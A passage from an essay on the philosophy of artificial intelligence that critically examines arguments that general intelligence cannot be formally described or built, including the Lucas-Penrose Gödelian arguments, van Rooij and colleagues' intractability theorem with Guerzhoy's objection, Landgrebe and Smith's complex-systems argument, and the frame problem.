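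Bakshi argues that these constraints are irreducible to one another in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's sense. Money is a standard example. It can be coins, paper or database entries, so no physical property is common to all money, and physics cannot replace economics. Bakshi infers that neither a single design advance nor scaling alone could produce artificial general intelligence.

That inference is doubtful. A single object can fit descriptions at several levels even if none of them reduces to another, and one change can affect several levels at once. For example, a new printing method may change both a banknote's chemistry and its value. Irreducible levels can also be described formally, as when economists write equations about money without reducing it to physics. If Bakshi is right, a complete account of intelligence would need several formal descriptions instead of one. Bakshi presents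 the list as provisional and takes the working definition of general intelligence from Legg and Hutter and from Chollet.

### A bad fit and an impossible one

An objection to these definitions may be that a particular one fits badly, or that no definition could fit. Almost all the objections above are of the first kind, and they tend to point to a fix. Legg and Hutter's measure cannot distinguish a table from an algorithm, so Choi adds the length of the description. It also leaves out how a system acquired its skill, so Chollet accounts for priors and experience. These fixes have flaws too, but critics could state those flaws exactly in the same mathematical language. Several imperfect definitions are weak evidence that a perfect one is impossible.

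The second complaint, that no equation can define intelligence, needs an argument that covers definitions nobody has yet proposed. Legg and Hutter report that people at conferences often told them it was obviously impossible to define intelligence with an equation, but that none could explain why.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though he accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. No equation is likely to satisfy everyone, because the everyday word may cover several things that people weigh differently, as "fitness" does. There is no single correct way to weigh running a marathon against lifting weights, but science can still describe muscles and lungs. Similarly, we could have a complete account of how a particular mind works and still disagree about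 how intelligent to call it.

Legg and Hutter think that if someone proved an upper limit on the scores of feasible machines, and people scored above it, this would show that human thought has an uncomputable element, which would count against computational description. Leike and Hutter's theorem about lookup tables greatly weakens this argument. Computable agents can come as close as we like to the highest possible score, so any such limit would have to come from the size or speed of real machines. People who exceeded it might just have brains that use their resources better.

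## Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorems

If people could do something that no computer can do, no program could fully reproduce human intelligence. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose believe that mathematical logic supplies an example. They start from two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The two theorems

A formal system for arithmetic starts from axioms about the whole numbers, such as the axiom that 0 does not come directly after any number. The standard system is Peano arithmetic. Euclidean geometry has a set of axioms that settles every statement in its language, and mathematicians might have hoped for the same in arithmetic. Gödel's first theorem, in a slightly stronger form due to J. Barkley Rosser, rules this out for any system F that meets three conditions:

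1. F is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
2. A program can list F's axioms.
3. F contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. Every such system is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its language. The theorem would be false without the condition that a program could list the axioms, because the set of all arithmetical truths is a consistent and complete set of axioms that no program could list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

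To find a statement that a formal system F cannot prove, Gödel gave every formula and every proof in F a code number. Routine calculation can check whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another, so statements about proofs can be rewritten as statements about numbers. Gödel then used this coding to construct a sentence G which states that no number encodes a proof of G in F, or in effect that F does not prove G.

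Suppose F proved G. Some number would then encode the proof, and a calculation in F would confirm this, so F would also prove that G is false. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since G states that F cannot prove G, G is true if F is consistent.

F can reproduce this reasoning. In his review *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman explains that Peano arithmetic already proves that G is true if and only if F is consistent.

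### Lucas's argument

Every program that prints theorems corresponds to a formal system, and every formal system to such a program, so Gödel's results apply to machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used them to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a fixed, finite set of rules and starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
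2. A machine that completely modelled the mind would be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. So there would be a Gödel sentence that this machine could not produce as true (from 1, 2 and Gödel's theorem).
4. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
5. So no machine completely models the mind.

Lucas lets the machine choose at random among the steps its rules allow, since this adds no new theorems. He also expects machines to outdo people in nearly every respect, so recent successes of AI systems in mathematics do not refute his argument.

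Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent presents a machine and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. A machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences endlessly is still a single machine, so there is a sentence that it cannot prove.

Turing replied to this kind of objection in 1950 that people also get questions wrong, and that outwitting a machine in this way is only a "petty triumph" over that one machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't need to beat them all at once, because anyone who claims that Lucas's mind is a machine must mean a particular machine, and if Lucas can do one thing that machine cannot, his mind is not that machine. This is a good answer if step 4 is true.

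Turing also suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have ideas of its own, just as a nuclear pile behaves differently above a critical size. Lucas accepts that engineers might build such a thing, but he would call it a mind and no longer a machine, because nobody could predict its behaviour from its parts and their starting state. He therefore objects to formal descriptions of minds, not to artificial minds.

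### What the mathematician knows

The weak point is step 4. Suppose a mathematician, Ruth, proves that if the system F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove this too. To do better than F, Ruth must assert the Gödel sentence outright, and for this she must know that F is consistent. Putnam made this criticism in 1960 of Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument.

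Ruth has good reasons to think that a familiar system such as Peano arithmetic is consistent. But in Lucas's argument, F is a complete model of Ruth's own mathematical abilities. It might have billions of rules, and she may not know that it describes her. To know that F is consistent, she would have to know that she could never prove two things that contradict each other.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether even a short list of axioms is consistent. He adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain routine check. If it is false, some number fails the check, and a calculation in Peano arithmetic can prove this, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the system is consistent.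 Anyone who knew whether the system was consistent would therefore know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

One could reply that the argument concerns what an ideal mathematician could do in principle. Koellner objects that Lucas cannot assume that such a mathematician could tell whether any given system is consistent. No Turing machine can do this, so Lucas would be assuming what he is trying to prove.

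Lucas recognizes that his argument requires knowledge of consistency. He points out that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and he thinks a person may use informal arguments from outside it. He says that people don't assert just anything, and that they withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict. He also holds that we must assume we are consistent to think at all, and that we can resolve to be consistent.

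These are reasons for Ruth to trust her own thinking, but they do not give her mathematical certainty. Resolving to remove contradictions does not show that none remain. Lucas himself mentions that the early, intuitive theory of sets seemed natural until it turned out to be inconsistent. If Ruth may assert only what she can prove, she cannot assert her own Gödel sentence. If she may also assert what she has good reason to believe, some of her assertions may be false or contradict one another, and Gödel's theorem may not apply to them.

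According to Lucas, Putnam suggested in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system has no unprovable sentence. Lucas replies that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, and that they treat contradictions as mistakes. He also considers a machine whose contradictions are hidden by a rule, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs, but he thinks such a rule is too arbitrary for a model of the mind.

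Lucas is right that people do not believe everything. However, a program could model a fallible person by specifying how she forms beliefs, overlooks conflicts between them and corrects some of her errors. It need not treat her beliefs as axioms and derive everything that follows from them. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem applies to actual people only if they never make mistakes and reason only by formal rules, and that psychological experiments contradict both assumptions.

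### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose defended a version of Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he stated it in terms of computations that never halt. Suppose that a procedure A tests whether other computations run for ever, and halts only when it establishes that one does. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it never establishes this wrongly. We number all computations that take a single number as input, and apply A to test whether computation *n* runs for ever on input *n*.

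A's computation on this question depends only on *n*, so it is one of the numbered computations, say number *k*. Now let *n* be *k*, so that A is applied to its own computation. If A halted, that would indicate that this same computation never halts, which would be false. Since A is sound, it never halts. We therefore know that the computation runs for ever, although A cannot establish this.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use any procedure that they could know to be sound. Koellner agrees that this follows, given suitable assumptions, but the conclusion leaves open that they use a sound procedure without being able to know it is sound. Penrose finds this hard to believe because mathematicians break proofs down into simple, obvious steps rather than following obscure rules on trust. But each step could be obvious to a mathematician even if the program that produced their sense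 of what is obvious were far too long for anyone to check.

The 1994 book also contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered more novel and interesting than the first. It tries to avoid the claim that Ruth knows her own system to be sound. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restated it along these lines:

1. Suppose that the system F contains every method of mathematical proof that is in principle open to me. For short, "I am F".
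2. Then F is sound, and so is F′, the system that consists of F and the extra assumption "I am F".
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just deduced this sentence from the supposition that I am F. Since F′ contains that supposition and all my methods of proof, F′ should be able to prove it too.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Penrose concludes from this that even if brain scientists presented Ruth with a system and excellent evidence that it was hers, she could prove them wrong.

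Chalmers and Daryl McCullough traced the contradiction to step 2, where the reasoner takes her own methods to be sound. They argued that a reasoner with complete confidence in her own soundness runs into contradiction whether or not she is a computer. If so, the argument proves too much, since it would count equally against a mind that worked in an uncomputable way.

Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only when a reasoner may make claims of any kind. He restricted his argument to claims that a particular computation never halts. An imaginary oracle that always answers such questions correctly could believe in its own correctness without contradiction, as long as it never included that belief among its answers.

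Logicians have since tried to state the argument exactly. The main difficulty is truth, because an unrestricted notion of truth allows paradoxes such as "This sentence is not true". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose's argument seems to need an unrestricted notion, which would make its premises inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a consistent system, DTK, in which statements about truth can themselves be true or false and Penrose's argument is invalid.

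*Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects, provided they concern only arithmetical formulas, but still finds Penrose's argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument, though it also describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds. Whether the argument works therefore depends on which rules for truth and provability one accepts, and someone who holds that the mind is computational has no obvious reason to accept the rules that favour Penrose.

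Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's book but did not think these errors alone undermined its main argument. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said Penrose's reasoning did not strengthen that conviction. Raatikainen lists Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Feferman and Shapiro among those who consider straightforward arguments of this kind flawed, and agrees with them.

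### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both.

Suppose that some machine can produce exactly the statements that people could in principle prove. Gödel assumes that people can prove only truths, so the machine's system is consistent. The first incompleteness theorem then implies that the machine cannot prove some arithmetical truth. People cannot prove that statement either, and since it is true, they cannot disprove it. So if such a machine exists, some problems are absolutely undecidable.

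An absolutely undecidable statement would be one that people could not settle with any axioms they could come to recognise as correct. An ordinary Gödel sentence is not undecidable in this sense. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger system that also covers sets of numbers can prove Peano arithmetic consistent. That system cannot prove its own consistency, but a still stronger one can prove it consistent, and so on.

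Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not claim to have proved it. He thought a proof might become possible once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about notions such as truth. He also thought that each half of his conclusion was evidence against materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be just the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are undecidable problems, mathematics cannot be purely our creation, because a creator knows everything about what he has created. The second inference is doubtful, since people invented the rules of chess and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

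Koellner examines Gödel's conclusion in a formal system called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, truth and what an idealised human mind could prove. This mind knows every truth of elementary logic and can draw every logical consequence. It proves only truths, and whenever it can prove something, it can also prove that it can. William Reinhardt showed that Gödel's disjunction follows from these assumptions. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also found out which claims about minds and machines are compatible with them:

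| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the idealised mind could prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind could prove that some such machine exists | Yes (Carlson) |
| The idealised mind could prove of a particular machine that it is such a machine | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims differ in the same way as knowing that some lottery ticket will win and knowing which one will. In a 1967 criticism of Lucas, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf had raised the possibility that each of us is a machine but cannot find out which one. Because the first claim is compatible with EAT, nobody can refute it from EAT's assumptions alone, and these seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose relied on. Koellner's later paper shows that neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted in DTK either. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem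 and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) likewise concludes that incompleteness alone does not support the case that the mind is not a machine, though precise versions of the disjunction are provable.

These results do not show that people are machines. They also concern an idealised mind that knows every truth of elementary logic. Nobody could even read most of these truths, because they contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner is sceptical of this idealisation, but grants it to give Lucas and Penrose every advantage.

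### Uncomputable physics in the brain

If Penrose is right that mathematical understanding is not computable, and if the brain produces it, then the brain must do something that no computer can simulate. Penrose (1990) thought this likely only where present physics has an important gap. He chose quantum collapse, in which a particle goes from a superposition, a combination of several possible states, to just one of them.

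Penrose suggested that gravity makes a superposition collapse even when nothing disturbs the object. The superposition would last for roughly *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is a measure of the gravitational energy that separates the alternative states. The greater the mass, the sooner the collapse. An atomic-scale superposition might last ten million years, while one involving a kilogram would last about 10⁻³⁷ seconds. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that superpositions of intermediate size form and collapse in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that these collapses produce conscious moments. Penrose holds that the outcomes of these collapses are neither random nor computable.

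This proposal predicts, among other things, that quantum states in microtubules last long enough to affect thought. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a warm brain would destroy these states in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas nerve impulses take about a thousandth of a second. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated that the states would last much longer.

Another prediction is that gravity causes collapse. In a related theory by Lajos Diósi, collapse jostles charged particles, which should make them give off faint radiation. Physicists looked for this radiation in a laboratory deep under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain and reported in 2020 that they had found less than the simplest version of the theory predicts. The result does not rule out versions in which collapse produces no radiation.

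Hameroff also expects anaesthetics to work by acting on microtubules. In a 2024 experiment, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules have some part in anaesthesia, but it is weak evidence for quantum effects, since microtubules also support the cell and help move materials through it.

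None of these tests addresses computability. A Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of ordinary quantum theory as accurately as anyone wants, and a quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, though it computes some much faster. If biologists found long-lasting superpositions in neurons, a program might need far more time to simulate a brain, but the discovery would not settle whether a program could do it. Random collapses would not support Penrose's argument either, since a computer can use a source of random numbers.

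Penrose's proposal requires collapse to follow a law whose results no program can calculate, and physicists have yet to find one. No list of experimental results could establish such a law directly, because any finite list can be computed by a program that contains it. The best evidence would be a well-confirmed theory of collapse with uncomputable consequences. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland have criticised the logic, physics and biology of the proposal. Penrose and Hameroff replied that these criticisms were highly misleading and in some respects factually incorrect.

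### A limit on systems, and perhaps on people

Gödel did prove that no single formal system of the kind he considered captures all arithmetical truth. This is a limit on describing numbers, and describing a mathematician is a different task. A program that reproduced Ruth's mathematical abilities would have to prove what she can prove, but it could also fail where she fails. It would leave out part of her ability only if she could establish something that it could not. (Jaeger and colleagues use Gödel's theorem as an analogy in their argument about relevance.)

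People may face a similar limit. An example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Other people can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would conclude from this that they have a mental ability Lucas lacks.

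## Arguments from intractability and complex systems

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and no program can. Other critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that some program could do whatever people do, but argue that nobody has a practical way to obtain it.

### Uncomputable and out of reach

No program can compute the halting function, however much time it has. For many other problems, a program can always find the answer but may take far too long. Suppose a host is choosing guests from a list of *n* people and must satisfy conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol". A computer could try all 2ⁿ possible guest lists. A machine that checks a billion lists a second would take about a thousandth of a second for 20 people, but about 40 trillion years for 100.

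A problem is tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The host's problem is *NP-hard*, which means a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this is unproved. Faster computers make little difference, because a machine a thousand times as fast could try all the lists for only about ten more people in the same time.

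A description of intelligence might be unattainable because nobody could run it, as with Block's table of conversations, which is too large to build. Even a compact program that runs quickly might be unattainable if nobody had a practical way to find it among all the other programs of its length. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) describe this difficulty in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable.

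### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to learn a program for human behaviour from examples. Each example consists of a situation and something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples come from a probability distribution D and contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They also allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so any difficulty must lie in finding the right one.

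The standard of success is very low. Let *n* be the greatest number of bits needed to describe a situation, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B(*s*) the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which:

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B(*s*)] ≥ |B(*s*)| / |B| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

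Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them in any situation. A behaviour chosen at random is then human-like 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², Ingenia's program has to be human-like only 1.01 per cent of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast either. According to what the paper calls the Ingenia theorem, even this task is intractable.

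### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We can picture it as a supply of cards, each with *n* bits on the front and one bit on the back. We are promised that either a short, fast program predicts the back of every card from its front, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which by drawing cards. Until someone finds the program, cards that follow a hidden rule may look random. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

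Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some tractable method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M a sample of cards, treating the fronts as situations and the backs as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on new cards. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
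5. This answer is very probably right. If a perfect program exists, M will find one that beats chance within a reasonable number of attempts. If not, M has nothing to find.
6. So M would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect them to differ from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive they seem. They say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

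They also reject modelling one capacity at a time. If engineers could tractably learn each part of cognition and tractably combine the parts, they could tractably learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Computation without building minds

Van Rooij and colleagues still accept computationalism, the view that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. Their argument is against what they call *makeism*, the belief that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists also think that nobody can explain cognition without building it.

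A working copy may explain little about the original, as sorting illustrates. One program alphabetises names by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by inserting each name in its place. Both produce the same list, so we cannot tell from the list which method was used. Human behaviour is likewise compatible with many different mechanisms. In a Radboud University news item, van Rooij and Guest draw a comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before they knew what caused the tides.

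Van Rooij and colleagues use intractability to improve formal descriptions of the mind. They want theorists to state exactly what problem a mental capacity solves and then ask whether anyone could solve it in a realistic time, rather than try to build minds. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people planning a party always find a guest list that satisfies every condition, if one exists. For long lists this would be intractable, so people cannot be doing it. The psychologist might propose instead that people satisfy most of the conditions, or that they satisfy all of them only when the conditions have some simple structure.

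### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof does not establish its main claim because it uses D in two senses. Van Rooij and colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Ingenia's task, but in the proof D can be any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time, such as the distribution of the cards.

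A method might learn human behaviour well but be useless with the cards. Step 5 would then fail, and there would be no contradiction. Requiring M to work on every distribution that a program can sample efficiently would make the proof valid, but the proof would then show only that no tractable method can learn everything a fast program can produce. Guerzhoy treats that result as well known, citing work by Leslie Valiant from 1984.

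Human behaviour is one highly structured distribution. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences are mostly grammatical. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because some puzzles of its kind are hard. The host's problem is NP-hard in general, but if every condition mentions at most two people, a computer can solve it quickly even for a very long list. Showing that tonight's guest list is hard to draw up would therefore require examining tonight's conditions.

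Guerzhoy also argues that the same proof would rule out things that machines have already learned. Nothing in the proof depends on the behaviours being human, so we could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right label for a photograph" and conclude that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton successfully trained a neural network to do this. Someone might reply that the network solved an intractable problem, so Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also make it intractable to learn a task that is certainly easy, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

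### Obstacles to repairing the proof

A better proof would have to concern human behaviour itself, which would require an exact definition of "human-like". Van Rooij and colleagues define success in terms of B(*s*), the behaviours that people might show in a situation *s*, but do not specify mathematically which behaviours these are. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that a known hard problem reduces to learning these behaviours.

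The proof would also have to allow for a learner's inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make it prefer some patterns to others. No learning method is best for every problem, but a method can be very good at problems that suit its biases. The 2012 network applied the same small filters across a picture, which works well for photographs because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Some other bias might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never discover such a bias, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

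One account of the theorem seems to leave room for this. Neerlandistiek, an online journal of Dutch language and literature, published a report in 2024 on a talk in which van Rooij presented the result. In the report's version, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Restricting the class of models is one way to give a learner a useful bias.

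A defender of the theorem might reply that some human behaviour is unlearnable. A person could calculate a cryptographic hash function with pencil and paper, for example, and its outputs look so random that a learner shown only inputs and outputs would have little hope of predicting new ones. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads. When they use paper, the data might include their written working, which might make the learning problem much easier. If someone removes the working to make the problem hard, the learner's failure is uninteresting, as is its failure to predict messages encrypted with a secret key.

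Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

His objection refutes the paper's main claim. The theorem still counts against a careless argument on the other side, which infers that engineers will find a program for the mind by machine learning because such a program exists. Some processes are computable, and even quick to run, but no general method can learn them from examples. If the mind were one of these, which the proof leaves open, a complete description of it would exist, but that would not mean anyone could find it by machine learning.

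Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe, because models already predict some human choices much better than chance. Suppose a program beat chance by 10 percentage points in situations that make up 1 per cent of human life and chose at random in all the others. Overall it would beat chance by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the margin required in the example with 1,000 behaviours. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but it also means that the theorem doesn't establish the level of complexity at which learning becomes impractical.

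### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think the trouble starts earlier, because no mathematical model can represent the brain well enough. They made this case in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it along these lines:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
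2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. This emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
4. Such a model of a complex system is mathematically impossible.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. One feature of a complex system is that averages over time and space lose information about how it behaves. Dice lack this feature, since throwing one die a thousand times reveals as much as throwing a thousand dice once. But in a conversation, the right reply may depend on details that an average over many conversations would hide. A complex system's next step also depends on more than the last one or two steps. For example, a remark at dinner may be a response to a quarrel from ten years ago.

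They infer that language offers "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". They would therefore deny that Dr Ingenia has the source of data that van Rooij and colleagues assume, and Guerzhoy's objection does not affect their own argument.

They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think an emulation would have very demanding requirements. In their view, scientists could explain or predict how the mind relates to the body only if they understood the functions of all the cells that contribute to consciousness, and in individual people rather than in general.

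### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport answers that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility with present mathematics. He says step 4 could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that there could never be a way to do so. The argument needs the stronger reading, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the weaker one. Turing proved that the halting problem is mathematically impossible to solve by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no similar proof.

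Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but say that a sufficient advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus. They add that leading scientists have ruled out such an advance, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before calculus could not have imagined it either. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite. Its authors reject the view that such systems are incomprehensible and call them "algorithmic".

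His other main objection concerns step 2. Researchers want a machine with human-level abilities, and people with those abilities differ from one another. A machine would therefore only need to fall within the human range, without matching any particular brain. It might also work differently. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

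Landgrebe and Smith reply in effect that rough models are not good enough for a machine that has to act in the real world, where "inexact predictions are insufficient". Their example is a system that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport points out that people also miss puns and sometimes respond badly under pressure. Similarly, a self-driving car does not need a mathematical guarantee of safety to be safer than a human driver.

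He also argues that every useful model leaves things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas in the balloon would have far more information than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure, but would find the balloon harder to fly. The world is itself a complex system, and people act in it with only partial knowledge. If they can manage without a perfect model, an intelligent machine might too.

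Rapaport is right that the book contains no proof of impossibility. One of its supporting claims also looked weak by the time he replied. Landgrebe and Smith said nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. In 2023 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. But his reply does not show that human-level AI is possible. It leaves open how accurate a partial model has to be, which only research on minds and machines can answer.

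### Forecasting weather and producing it

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they claim that the results of approximating a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". Errors in weather forecasts grow this way. If a forecast starts with an error of a tenth of a degree, and the error doubles every two days, it will be almost 13 degrees after two weeks. Making the first measurement ten times as accurate would delay an error of that size by less than a week.

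Rapaport takes the remark about exponential error to suggest that complete models of complex systems are intractable, like the hardest versions of the host's problem. But errors that grow exponentially are different from calculations that take exponentially long. In the weather example, the computer may have plenty of time to calculate a forecast, but the forecast fails because the starting data are slightly wrong. A system can therefore be computable, and even quick to simulate, while its particular course remains unpredictable.

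A model that cannot forecast the weather on a given day next year can still produce realistic weather. Over a simulated century, it may produce cold winters, warm summers and storms that behave like real ones and form about as often, though on different dates. Exponentially growing errors make the simulation diverge from the actual weather, but they do not necessarily make it unrealistic.

Similarly, a model of a chess player that started with a tiny error about the state of her brain might soon choose different moves from hers and still play as well as she does. This kind of error does not count against Chalmers's emulation argument, which requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith's step 3 requires prediction, but engineers do not need it to reproduce an ability.

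The weather example gives Rapaport's side only limited support. Weather models work because physicists know the equations for how air, heat and water move, and because meteorologists can check the results against long records. If a model's equations are wrong, and not just its starting data, the simulated climate may drift until it no longer resembles any real one. Nobody has equally reliable equations for how a brain produces thought. A brain emulation might therefore go wrong in ways that make it unintelligent, and not merely different from the person it was based on.

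## The argument that relevance cannot be formalised

People can manage with partial models of the world only because they usually attend to the parts that matter. Some philosophers and biologists think formal description fails to capture this ability. They argue that no program could completely solve the problem of picking out what matters in a situation with no fixed list of features to consider. The debate grew out of a technical difficulty in early artificial intelligence.

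### The frame problem

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup from the kitchen table to a desk. It works by logical deduction from statements about the house and rules about its actions. One rule is that when the robot moves a cup to a place, the cup is then at that place. The robot cannot deduce from this that the cup is still blue or that the window is still shut, because the rule doesn't exclude the possibility that moving cups opens windows. Its programmers could add a statement for everything that each action leaves unchanged. But with 100 actions and 1,000 facts about the house, they would need nearly 100,000 statements, most of them too obvious for a person to think of.

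John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. As Lormand explains in *Frame Problem* (1998), it first arose in the situation calculus, a logical system for representing a changing world. The natural remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to expect a change. The robot must then be able to withdraw conclusions. For example, it should assume that the cup is still full, but drop that assumption if it learns that the cup tilted.

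In ordinary logic, new information never overturns a valid conclusion, so logicians developed systems in which it can. Early versions sometimes gave absurd results. In a well-known example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a turkey. The logic allowed the expected outcome, but it also allowed one in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the turkey survived, because both outcomes involve the same number of exceptions to the general rule that things stay as they are. Later systems avoid such results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

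Philosophers use the same name for a wider problem. The robot may know that moving a cup does not normally affect the window, but it still has to decide what to check before it acts. Usually it can ignore the window, but if the window is open and the cup is holding down papers, moving the cup may let them blow across the room. The robot cannot go through everything it knows to see whether each item matters, because that is the work it needs to avoid.

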